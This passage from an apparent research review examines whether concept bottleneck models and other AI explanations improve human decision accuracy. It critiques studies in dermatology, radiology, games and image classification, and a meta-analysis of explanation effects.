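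The researchers counted a decision as agreement if it matched any answer the model had shown for that item, before, during or after editing. By this measure, people agreed with the model on 86.7% of the blackjack hands they edited and 77.1% of those they didn't (one-tailed p = .041 for the effect of editing). But their decisions matched the model's first suggestion on 46 of the 60 edited hands (76.7%), almost the same rate as on unedited hands. Decisions matched the final suggestion on 50 of the edited hands and at least one suggestion on 52.

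This rise does not necessarily mean that people trusted the model more, because a player who has already decided to stand can move the sliders until the model suggests standing. Furby expected people to keep editing until they agreed with the model's output. Agreement reached this way provides no independent support for the player's decision.

The counting rule causes a bigger problem in the dermatology study, which had only two possible diagnoses. Once an edit had switched the model from one to the other, the clinician would count as agreeing whichever they chose. The researchers report that agreement on edited photographs rose from 65.6% to 78.1%, and they interpret this as increased trust. But agreement was 65.6% with both the model's first diagnosis and its final one, so the whole increase comes from counting matches with any diagnosis the model gave.

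They also argue that clinicians trusted the model too much when leaving the concepts unedited, because the clinicians agreed with it on 81.8% of those photographs, while it was right on only 70% of all ten. But clinicians probably edited more often when the model looked wrong. If so, the model was right on more than 70% of the photographs they left unedited, and agreeing with it there may have been justified.

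The evidence of overreliance in blackjack is also weak. With the accurate model, people who used the sliders agreed with the model more on the hands they edited, but they scored 83.8% overall, compared with 86.6% for people who had sliders and ignored them. Chance could easily produce that gap, and people edited only about 20 hands with this model.

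## Clinicians given diagnoses with medical concepts

All 12 clinicians in the dermatology study by Furby and colleagues saw concepts, so the study could not show whether the concepts helped. Two larger studies measured how accurately clinicians diagnosed melanoma when they saw an AI's diagnosis with and without medical features. The features did not significantly improve accuracy among the 116 clinicians in the first study. They raised it by 2.8 percentage points among the 76 dermatologists in the follow-up, but the model in that study was not strictly a CBM.

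### How the melanoma model reaches a diagnosis

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a model that distinguishes melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles) in photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 such photographs with features from a fixed list. Ten of the features, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of the lesion, point to melanoma. Another eight, such as a single pattern in a single colour, point to a nevus.

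The network detects the features, and a simple rule then gives a diagnosis of melanoma if at least two melanoma features are found and nevus otherwise. On test images the model had a balanced accuracy of 81%, about the same as an ordinary network (80%). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas recognised and the share of nevi recognised, so a model cannot score well by calling everything a nevus.

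This fits the definition of a CBM because the diagnosis depends only on the detected features. The label predictor is unusual because the researchers set the rule themselves, choosing the threshold that best balanced missed melanomas against false alarms. A wrongly detected feature changes the diagnosis only if it raises the count from one to two, so one error among four detected melanoma features has no effect. Clinicians could not change the features, so the study tested fixed concepts.

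The rule does not use nevus features, so when the model answered "nevus" and displayed one of them as an explanation, that feature was not the reason for the answer. The most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", a nevus that looks like a melanoma. A clinician cannot check this feature without first deciding what the lesion is. One of the dermatologists who labelled the photographs had chosen it for most of the nevi, and all the dermatologists knew the true diagnosis as they worked.

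### A gain from the diagnosis, but little more from the features

Each clinician judged 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked without AI in the first round and saw the model's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw features the model detected, an outline of where it found them, and a note on whether the evidence was strong. Of the 116 people who finished, 82 were board-certified dermatologists, 33 were still in training and one was a specialist nurse. Seven came from a pilot study and skipped the first round, so the comparison with unaided work covers 109 people.

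As in the study by Furby and colleagues, there were only two possible diagnoses, so the published figures show roughly how the clinicians handled right and wrong advice, if the model was correct on 81% of the lesions:

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Right when the model is right | not reported | about 81% | about 83% |
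| Right when the model is wrong | not reported | 37% | 32% |

The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by about six points (p < .0001). Adding the features raised it by less than one point more (p = .34). With the features, 52 people did better than before, 34 did worse and 30 scored the same. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests the features' true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about one point to a gain of about three, so the study is good evidence against a large benefit.

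The features seem to have made clinicians agree with the model slightly more often whether or not it was right. Overall agreement rose significantly (p = .009), but the rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not significant (p = .126). Because the model was right about four times as often as it was wrong, the extra agreement slightly improved accuracy on balance. But clinicians would have scored about 81% by accepting every diagnosis, about eight percentage points more than they scored with the features.

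This comparison avoids a problem in the sparrow experiment, where only the concept groups had learned which features to look for. Here almost everyone had worked with the full list of features before seeing the plain AI diagnosis, because in the first round they had to select the features that supported their own diagnosis and mark them on the photograph. The small difference between the last two rounds is therefore a closer estimate of the effect of seeing the model's features, rather than of being taught them.

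Chanda and colleagues emphasise that confidence rose by 12% and trust by 18% when clinicians saw the features (p < .0001 for both). On the ten-point scales that the clinicians used, however, average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to just under 7, increases of only 3% to 4%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image. This exaggerates increases, because a rating that goes from 2 to 4 rises by 100%, while one that goes from 4 to 2 falls by only 50%. Trust also depended heavily on whether the clinician and the model agreed, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they did not.

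### The order of the rounds, and the clinicians' experience

Everyone went through the rounds in the same order. The first round took up to 30 minutes because of the marking, while the second took 10 to 12. Some of the six-point gain could come from practice or from the lighter task in the second round. A control group that diagnosed the lesions twice without AI would have shown how much.

The order also affects the comparison between the plain diagnosis and the features. Because the features came last, practice would have improved the results with them, while boredom with a third set of photographs would have worsened those results. A smaller study with three fixed stages, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had a similar result. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from scans. An AI's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Explanations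 reduced it further to 14.3 days, but that change could easily be due to chance (p = .6).

Clinicians with more dermoscopy experience tended to gain more from the features, though the correlation was weak (0.2, p = .03). Those who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy did better with the features than with the diagnosis alone. Those who rarely used a dermatoscope had the highest accuracy of any group with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw the features.

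Descriptions such as "eccentrically located structureless area" may plausibly help only people who already use them. But part of the decline among the least experienced may be due to chance, because a group that stands out for its high score in one round tends to score lower in the next. The follow-up study found no relation between experience and benefit (correlation −0.08, p = .55), although it measured experience by years as a dermatologist, not by how often people used a dermatoscope.

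Even specialists often chose different features for the same lesion. The researchers scored the overlap between the lists clinicians had selected in the first round as twice the number of shared features divided by the total length of both lists. If one clinician chooses grey patterns and black dots and another chooses grey patterns and white lines, the score is 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5. Pairs of clinicians averaged 0.28, and the overlap between clinicians and the model was 0.27.

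The clinicians could have seen the same things despite the low scores, because they were choosing features to justify a diagnosis. Two people could both notice the black dots and only one of them list it, and people who disagreed about the diagnosis would naturally pick different features. Still, familiar medical vocabulary did not lead the clinicians to describe each lesion the same way. When the model listed features that a clinician had not chosen, this was only weak evidence that either was wrong.

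### A small gain in the eye-tracking study

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison while recording where dermatologists looked. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions with only the AI's diagnosis to help, then the same 16 with features added, at least two weeks later. The study had no round without AI, so it cannot show how much the AI itself helped.

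| | Dermatologists | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and features | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working online, with a webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | .018 |
| On site, with an eye-tracking device | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | .31 |
| Everyone | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | .013 |

This is one of the few significant gains in accuracy from adding concepts to an AI's answer, but it amounts to less than half an extra correct answer per person. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 scored the same. Everyone again saw the features last, so practice or extra care in the second round could have produced the whole gain. The researchers cite evidence that radiologists seldom recognise images they have seen before, but people can get better at a task without remembering particular images. However, the 2024 study used the same order and accuracy rose by only 0.9 points in its last round, so practice does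 not reliably produce a gain of this size.

The 25 on-site participants made 400 decisions in each round. They agreed with the model on 85.5% of them before seeing the features and 88.8% afterwards, a rise of 3.3 points, while their accuracy rose by 2.3 points. These figures imply that they gained about 2.8 points by accepting correct advice more often and lost about half a point by accepting wrong advice more often. The numbers are small, but the pattern matches the 2024 study and the sparrow experiment.

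The features did not reduce the effort the task took. Dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when the features were on the screen, and at more still when the dermatologists disagreed with the model (an average of 22.7 stops per image, compared with 16.7 when they agreed). They evidently looked harder at the cases where they disagreed, but eye movements cannot show whether they were checking the features or only looking at the lesion again.

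The main difficulty in using this result as evidence for CBMs is that the model tested does not compute its diagnosis from the features. The original network did, but it could learn only from photographs with labelled features, which limited its accuracy. The researchers therefore added a separate output that predicts the diagnosis directly and can also learn from photographs without feature labels. Balanced accuracy rose to 86.5% on images from the same sources as the training data, but the features and the diagnosis can now contradict each other, and correcting a feature would not change the diagnosis. The study shows that displaying medical features next to a diagnosis may help a little, but a model can display them without a bottleneck.

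Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons why the features helped in the eye-tracking study and not in the earlier one. In the eye-tracking study, the dermatologists only had to diagnose, without also rating their confidence and trust. The model was also more accurate. Finally, the screen showed only the feature the model detected with the highest confidence, whereas Chanda and colleagues say the earlier study showed every feature, including doubtful ones. This last reason is uncertain because, according to the 2024 paper, that study showed a separate explanation only for features detected with high confidence, or for the single most likely feature if there were none.

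The two results may not conflict, since a gain of one or two points is compatible with both. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between 0.9 and 2.8 points about one time in five. Both studies offered participants credit as collaborators, and more than 30 names appear in both papers, so many of the dermatologists in the follow-up had probably used the feature list before.

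### Accuracy and usefulness in other medical studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of an AI's output. They count six as concept-based and conclude that such explanations show promise for clinical decisions. The main text names five of the six:

| Study | Images | Method, as the review classifies it | Did it measure clinicians' decisions? |
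|---|---|---|---|
| Hamm and colleagues | Prostate MRI | TCAV | Yes |
| Storås and colleagues | Digestive tract | TCAV and others | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues | Chest x-rays | TCAV and others | Yes |
| Bashir and colleagues | Fetal ultrasound | CBM | No |
| Gareau and colleagues | Skin lesions | CBM | No |

TCAV measures, after training, how strongly a concept influences an ordinary network's answers. By the review's classification, neither of the two CBM studies tested whether clinicians made better decisions, and the studies that did test decisions used other methods.

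The favourable verdict on decisions is also based on very few people. Storås and colleagues had five clinicians and the prostate study had seven, and Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten as having a high risk of bias. Their review includes neither of the melanoma studies by Chanda's group, although both were published before its search ended in November 2025. Together, those two studies have far more participants and less encouraging results than the concept-based studies whose results the review describes.

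The prostate study reports the largest benefit. In *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI*, Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023) trained a model on scans from 1,224 men. The model finds lesions, classifies them and justifies each classification with features from PI-RADS, the standard scheme radiologists use to score how suspicious a lesion looks, from 1 to 5. Experts judged the model's explanations correct in 80% of cases.

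The researchers then compared readings with and without the model. With its help, non-expert readers assessing lesions scored 3, the uncertain middle of the scale, were more confident (4.1 versus 3.4 out of 5, p = .007) and 58 seconds faster (p = .009). Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that their accuracy also rose by 18 percent and their sensitivity, the share of cancers they recognised, by 38 percent. It gives no starting figures and does not specify whether the increases are in percentage points.

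The comparison was with unaided reading, so any real gain in accuracy could come entirely from the model's answer, as most of the gain did in the 2024 melanoma study. The prostate study also reported gains only for the less expert members of a group of seven, and only on the most ambiguous lesions.

The fetal ultrasound study is much larger and did use a CBM, but its main findings are ratings. Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, adapted a model whose concepts cover image quality and anatomical landmarks and serve as feedback to the person doing the scan. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found the model's outlines of the anatomy useful in 72.4% of cases and its landmark and quality explanations useful in 75%.

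Those ratings do not measure accuracy, but feedback on scans may be a promising use for concepts. Someone who learns that a landmark is missing from the image can move the probe and try again, which is useful whether or not the concept helps anyone judge a diagnosis. A study could test this benefit by comparing the quality of the scans people produce with and without the feedback.

### One medical student guiding a chest x-ray model

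Medical papers about correcting concepts often involve no clinicians. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025), for example, imitated a clinician's corrections by replacing all of its skin-lesion model's concept predictions with the true values. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a medical student and a non-expert guided the model.

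Their model is closely related to a CBM. For each concept, such as fluid in the lung, it stores examples from training images. It finds the part of a new x-ray that most resembles each example and computes the diagnosis from the similarity scores. A user can reject a concept, which sets its scores to zero, or draw boxes around regions the model should focus on or ignore. The two people intervened only when the model was uncertain, meaning its two most likely diagnoses were less than 30 percentage points apart.

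The researchers measured the model's F1 score, averaged over the possible diagnoses, on a set of x-rays for tuberculosis:

| Who guided the model | How | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No guidance | 94.4 |
| Non-expert | Boxes | 94.5 |
| Medical student | Boxes | 94.7 |
| Medical student | Rejecting concepts | 95.1 |
| Medical student | Both | 94.9 |
| Simulated user with the true location of the disease | Boxes | 94.9 |

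Rejecting concepts helped most, but only by 0.7 points, and combining it with boxes gave a slightly worse result. With one person in each role and no significance tests, the ranking could easily change with a different student. There was also little room for improvement, since the model was already highly accurate and people saw only its undecided cases. Choosing cases this way means users don't have to look for errors, which people did poorly in the email and sparrow experiments, but it also means nobody corrects the model when it is confident and wrong.

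The student never gave a final diagnosis, so the test measured only the model's accuracy. But it shows that corrections from a real person with some medical training can slightly improve a model's answers. Most earlier evidence for this came from simulated users.

In a separate test, a doctor reviewed the model's 1,400 stored examples and removed 14 that did not show what they were supposed to. Afterwards, when the model detected tuberculosis, the place in the image it relied on most was inside the diseased area 79.5% of the time, up from 60.9%. Its F1 score fell slightly, from 94.4 to 94.0. Huy and colleagues suspect that some of the original model's accuracy came from misleading shortcuts in the images. An expert can therefore make a model's reasoning more sensible without making its answers more accurate, at least on test images that contain the same shortcuts.

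### What expert participants add, and what the test cases leave out

Unlike online volunteers, clinicians can judge many of the concepts for themselves and have an independent opinion about the diagnosis, so a study can show whether the AI adds anything to real expertise. However, clinicians already use many of the concepts in their daily work, which may limit the benefit. Beginners learned what to look for from the sparrow concepts, but a dermatologist already looks for grey patterns and irregular edges.

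Because clinicians are hard to recruit, most studies have few of them, and each one sees few cases. In the 2024 melanoma study, each clinician judged seven melanomas, so one changed answer moved their score for recognising melanomas by 14 percentage points.

The cases also differ from those in a clinic. Half of the lesions in each melanoma study were melanomas, and all had been biopsied because they looked suspicious, whereas most lesions that dermatologists see are clearly harmless. The men in the prostate study had all had biopsies too, and an unusually large share had serious cancer. When disease is rarer, false alarms make up more of the errors, so an explanation that makes people more willing to accept a warning could do more harm than it did in the study.

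The clinicians in the melanoma studies worked from a photograph alone. They could not ask whether the mole had changed, look at the patient's other moles or consider a family history of melanoma. This information could help clinicians diagnose more accurately without the model and notice the model's mistakes, as could the sender's address that was missing from the email experiment.

The 2024 study also scored clinicians on their diagnoses and not on their decisions about which lesions to remove, which matter more directly to a patient. Clinicians could answer "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)", and the researchers counted both nevus answers as the same diagnosis. A clinician who chose "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma was therefore marked wrong, although in practice the lesion would have been removed and a laboratory would have found the cancer. Accuracy in deciding which lesions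 to remove could have changed more or less than diagnostic accuracy did.

No trial in routine care appears to have measured whether medical concepts make clinicians more accurate. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, only four of which took place in a clinical setting with real or nearly real patient encounters. They describe only one of the four, the fetal ultrasound study, as concept-based, and they list no measure of accuracy for it. They also found no randomised controlled trial of explanations in clinical care and no study that tracked patient outcomes. Explanations are rarely evaluated in ultrasound research as a whole. Of the 387 studies in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* (2026), only 17 reported any evaluation of the explanations beyond displaying them.

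## Studies that measured learning, understanding or model repair instead of team accuracy

Several experiments often cited in discussions of CBMs measured how much people learned from concepts, how well they understood a model, or how much they improved it, rather than how accurately they decided with its help. These results support the claim that CBMs help people decide more accurately only if such measures predict decision accuracy, and an experiment with photographs of food gives reason to doubt that they do.

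### The same explanations in two tasks

Researchers often evaluate explanations with a proxy task, such as asking people to predict the AI's answer, instead of the real task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran one experiment with a proxy task and another with real decisions, using the same 24 photographs of meals. Each question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised, which is close to a list of detected concepts, or by showing four photographs of similar meals.

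In the proxy experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the meals for themselves. Of these, 65 also saw the AI's answers, with one kind of explanation in each half of the session.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Photographs (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| More trusted explanation | Photographs (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
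| Accuracy with ingredient lists | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |
| Accuracy with photographs | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |

The proxy task showed no difference in accuracy between the two explanations. When people made real decisions, they followed the AI's mistakes more often with ingredient lists (p = .01), even though they preferred and trusted those explanations. Preference and trust ratings, including the trust ratings in the 2024 melanoma study, are therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

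Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can ignore it when making a decision. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

The decision experiment is also a rough test of something like fixed concepts. People got 46% right without AI, 68% with only its answer and 74% with an explanation of either kind (p = .02 for the difference between 68% and 74%). Accuracy with ingredient lists works out to about 73% from the figures in the table. The significance test treated about 2,000 answers as independent, but they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom were in the answer-only group. The evidence that explanations improved accuracy is therefore weaker than the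 p-value suggests, although the researchers got the same main results when they repeated the experiment.

### Learning to play from concepts

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) used concepts to explain an expert AI's moves in two computer games, Connect 4, where players try to line up four tokens, and Lunar Lander, where they fire engines to land a spacecraft. Beginners practised twice, played three scored games alone, watched the expert play three games of Connect 4 or one of Lunar Lander, and then played three more scored games alone. Each group of 15 people saw a different kind of explanation while watching. For example, a concept explanation might be that a Connect 4 move takes control of the centre and makes three in a row.

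The table shows how much the average score per move changed between the two sets of scored games:

| Explanation of the expert's moves | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The move only | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The move and its estimated value | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Concepts | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Concepts, filtered and grouped | not tested | +0.16 |

In Connect 4, people who saw concepts improved significantly more than any group that did not. In Lunar Lander, the full list of concepts helped people no more than having no explanation. The list often had four or more concepts at once, and many of them stayed the same from one moment to the next. People improved when the researchers kept only the concepts that mattered immediately and merged repeated explanations.

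The scoring may have favoured the concept groups, because Das and colleagues gave points for the same things the explanations described. A Connect 4 move earned ten points for winning, five for blocking the opponent's win, and one each for holding the centre or making three in a row. Someone who learned to hold the centre could score higher without winning more often.

Participants had no AI support during the scored games, which is the larger problem with using this result to support CBMs as decision aids. The study compared their play before and after a lesson, so it could not show whether they would accept good advice and reject bad advice. Das and colleagues themselves suggest using such explanations as a "teaching tool". Their system was also not a CBM, because a separate model matched explanations to moves that the expert had already chosen.

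The result makes it more plausible that some of the gain in the sparrow experiment came from the list of concepts that only the concept groups read, rather than from the model's output.

Participants were poor judges of their own progress. Every group tended to agree that they had improved, including the group that saw no explanations, whose average score fell slightly.

### How well people recognise concepts

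People can correct a CBM only if they can tell which concepts are present. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they can, with 125 people recruited online who each saw ten photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups marked which concepts were present, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group. As they marked concepts, the screen updated the scores of four possible scene types, using a weighted sum like the label predictor in a simple CBM. Participants then chose the scene type they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example photographs for each scene type instead of concepts.

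| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | not applicable |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row counts the scene type that scored highest, given the concepts a person marked, as that person's answer. The researchers used only photographs for which the true concepts lead to the model's answer, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. This is close to an oracle experiment, except that real people marked the concepts, and more than a third of the answers were wrong.

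These participants had to supply every value themselves, whereas a CBM user has the easier job of starting from the model's values and changing only the wrong ones. The study also scored people on whether they matched the model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. It therefore measured understanding of the model, using the kind of proxy task that Buçinca and colleagues criticise. Even on that measure, the small advantage of concepts over example photographs could easily be due to chance.

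The widely cited limit of 32 concepts also comes from this paper. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants how closely explanations of different lengths matched the model and asked which they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64, so the limit reflects what people like. Participants were already worse at recognizing concepts when shown 16 instead of 8, which supports a much shorter list, such as the six concepts that Bogani and colleagues chose with this study in mind.

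Concepts can also be hard for models to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that a network was worse at detecting a toilet, a shower or a bathtub than at recognising a bathroom. When concepts are harder to detect than the answer, the case for CBMs as decision aids is weaker because users have more errors to find.

### Whether people notice that a model uses the wrong features

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) studied whether people recognise when a model correctly detects a feature but is wrong to use it. They showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks and a simulated AI's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. Participants first said whether the verdict was correct. They then saw five "concept images", other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

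The AI appears to use features that stay the same across all five images and to ignore features that vary. If every image has the same background, the AI may be relying on it and could fail at another location. An instruction video had warned participants that images could be too similar and explained why this was a problem.

Participants rated the AI higher for using relevant features, giving it an average of 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. The direction the person faced and what they were doing had smaller effects. But participants did not penalise the AI for using the background. Its average rating was 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied (p = .100). Of the 59 participants, 40 barely distinguished between the two, 14 preferred the same background and five preferred a varied one. When the distance varied,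 meaning the AI had missed the most relevant feature, participants rated it higher if the background stayed the same (p = .010).

An earlier study by Müller, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), used similar railway images. According to Müller and Klausing, participants gave equally low ratings to an AI that had formed a sensible general concept, such as people doing various things on the tracks, and to one that consistently showed the wrong action.

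These ratings cannot show whether concepts improve decisions, because participants judged each verdict before they saw the concept images. The participants were also novices, and the images were unnamed. A CBM might make the problem easier to notice, since a user who reads "gravel" in a list of concepts does not have to work out what five photographs have in common. Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which people did detect such biases when the explanation isolated the feature responsible. However, names do not help users detect leakage, where the number labelled "striped chest" contains information about something else.

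### Repairing a model by removing concepts

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) provides the best evidence that people can use concepts to improve a model. The method turns an existing network into a CBM by finding, for each concept, a pattern in the network's internal activity that signals it. A simple predictor then computes the answer from the strength of these patterns.

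The user study used models trained on misleading photographs. In one case, every training photograph of a keyboard contained a cat, while the test photographs had none. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers each worked on nine such models. They saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class and chose which to remove, without learning how accurate the model was before or after. Removing "cat" sets its weight for "keyboard" to zero, which changes the model's behaviour on all future photographs, whereas an intervention changes only one answer.

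Participants removed an average of 3.65 concepts per model, in about 34 seconds. The models' accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain came from which concepts people chose. A program that used the test photographs to choose concepts reached 74.0%, only slightly better than the participants. Every participant improved accuracy on average across the nine models.

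The participants succeeded at something the email and sparrow users found difficult, but their task was different. They only had to recognize, once per model, that a cat is a poor reason to classify something as a keyboard. They did not have to inspect a photograph or detect an error in a particular case.

Nobody in the study used a repaired model to make decisions. The formula for team accuracy gives an idea of how much a repair would help someone who did. Rearranged, it reads

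team accuracy = h0 + q·(h1 − h0)

so a rise in the model's accuracy, q, raises team accuracy by that amount times (h1 − h0), if people handle right and wrong advice as before. In the sparrow experiment, h1 − h0 was about 0.30 with label-only advice and 0.40 with fixed concepts. A model ten points more accurate would therefore have made those people only three or four points more accurate.

Users would also get this benefit without seeing any concepts, because a developer could remove the misleading ones before release and give users only the model's answer. The study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues is therefore a good argument for using concepts to debug a model, which is a separate question from whether to show them to users.

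### Editing a profile of interests

Furby and colleagues cite a CBM-inspired recommender of research papers that describes a person's interests as a list of concepts, which the person can edit. Twenty computer science researchers used it and saved the papers that interested them. Their edits improved three measures of how highly the system ranked those papers, with relative gains of 20% to 47%. The largest gain was from 50.9 to 74.8 on a scale of 0 to 100.

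The researchers also used a comparison system without concepts, in which they could only exclude papers from the set that represented their interests. Its recommendations improved by 18% to 40%, and the difference in gains between the two systems was not statistically significant. Much of the improvement may therefore come from letting people give feedback of any kind.

A more basic reason this result does not carry over to diagnosing a lesion or identifying a bird is that users are the authority on what interests them. They mostly adjusted the recommendations by choosing which concepts to focus on or exclude, and a paper counted as a good recommendation if the user saved it. A dermatologist who changes "ulcer" to "not detected", by contrast, can be wrong about both the ulcer and the diagnosis. A better list of papers may save a researcher time, but the study did not test whether anyone made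 a more accurate decision with it.

*Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024), which applies editable profiles to searching for papers, is even further from a test of decisions. It had two computer scientists edit profiles for 45 queries and measured whether the search results improved. The profiles came from a dataset, so the annotators were judging relevance on behalf of other people.

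### Steering a classifier without concepts

The bird study by Nguyen and colleagues did measure decisions, but its users could only choose which patches of a photograph the classifier compared. They were about one percentage point more accurate with these controls than with a fixed explanation. A rough calculation from the published spread suggests that the effect of the controls could be anywhere from a loss of about five points to a gain of about six. Furby and colleagues swap the two results when they report this study, so the small gain appears as a loss.

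The controls made little difference to how often people accepted the classifier's right answers or rejected its wrong ones. When the classifier was right, users accepted its answer 86.8% of the time with the controls and 85.2% without them. When it was wrong, they rejected its answer 59.4% of the time with the controls and 60.1% without them. The study had no group that saw only the classifier's label, so it cannot show whether the explanation itself helped.

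Choosing a patch gives the classifier less information than correcting a concept does. A user can direct it to the chest but cannot specify that the chest is striped, so the classifier may still get the pattern wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also note that most of the birds were centred and clearly visible, which left little reason to redirect the classifier. They expect the controls to be more useful in cluttered scenes, where a model is more likely to rely on the wrong part of the image.

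## What trials of other AI explanations lead one to expect

The experiments on CBMs are few and small, but researchers have tested other kinds of explanation on thousands of people. Judging by those trials, adding an explanation to an AI's answer probably raises people's accuracy by one or two percentage points on average, which is too small a gain for any of the CBM experiments to detect.

### The average gain

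In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled the results of 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose between set answers. Haag left out studies that asked people to predict the model's answer, the kind of proxy task that Buçinca and colleagues criticised. The comparison of explained AI with no support covers 4,589 participants, and the comparison of explained AI with AI advice alone covers 7,706.

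To combine tasks of different difficulty, Haag used the standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. The results of the email and sparrow experiments imply a spread of roughly 15 percentage points, which makes it possible to translate the figures:

| Explained AI compared with | Standardised difference (95% interval) | Gain in accuracy, for a spread of 15 points | Share of the comparison group that the average person with explanations would beat |
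|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | about 8 points (4 to 11) | 70% |
| The AI's answer alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | about 1.4 points (0.2 to 2.4) | 54% |

CBMs have done about as well as one would expect from trials of other AI explanations. People with concepts were more accurate than unaided people by seven points on the emails and nine or ten on the sparrows, and more accurate than people with label-only advice by two to four points. Chanda and colleagues found gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points from adding medical features, which are also close to the average.

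The benchmark also helps to interpret the non-significant results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of g, a study needs about 16 / g² people in each group, which is nearly 2,000 for a difference of 0.09. With 85 people in each group, the sparrow experiment had that chance only if the true difference was at least about 0.43, or more than six percentage points. An experiment of that size would probably miss a typical gain from explanations, so its failure to find one is weak evidence about whether concepts are better or worse than other explanations.

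In the comparison with plain AI advice, Haag estimates that about half of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. Most of these real differences came from five of the 68 results. Without those five, the average was almost the same (0.10), but the share of real variation fell to 15%. Explanations that help much more than average therefore seem to be rare.

### Larger effects in weaker studies

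Even the small average gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear random assignment, no published analysis plan, and the removal of participants after assignment. The added gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk (p = .02 for the difference). With a spread of 15 points, these are gains of about 0.8, 1.7 and 4.2 points.

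Only four studies had a high risk of bias. Without them, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .06). But when Haag compared explained AI with no support, the low-risk studies showed larger gains than the high-risk ones, so bias probably does not account for the benefit of AI support as a whole.

The best result for CBMs, the seven-point lead over label-only advice in the sparrow experiment, would also score lower under Haag's criteria because it depended on excluding participants who had never used the controls.

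### Does the kind of explanation matter?

Haag compared the three kinds of explanation that researchers test most often. Feature attribution marks the parts of the input that counted for or against the AI's answer, counterfactuals describe a small change to the input that would have changed the answer, and example-based explanations show similar cases.

| Explanation | Gain over the AI's answer alone | 95% interval |
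|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between them were not significant (p = .49), but the intervals for the last two are so wide that either could be noticeably better or worse than feature attribution. Haag did not test concept models as a class, and most of the studies used explanations generated after an ordinary model had been trained.

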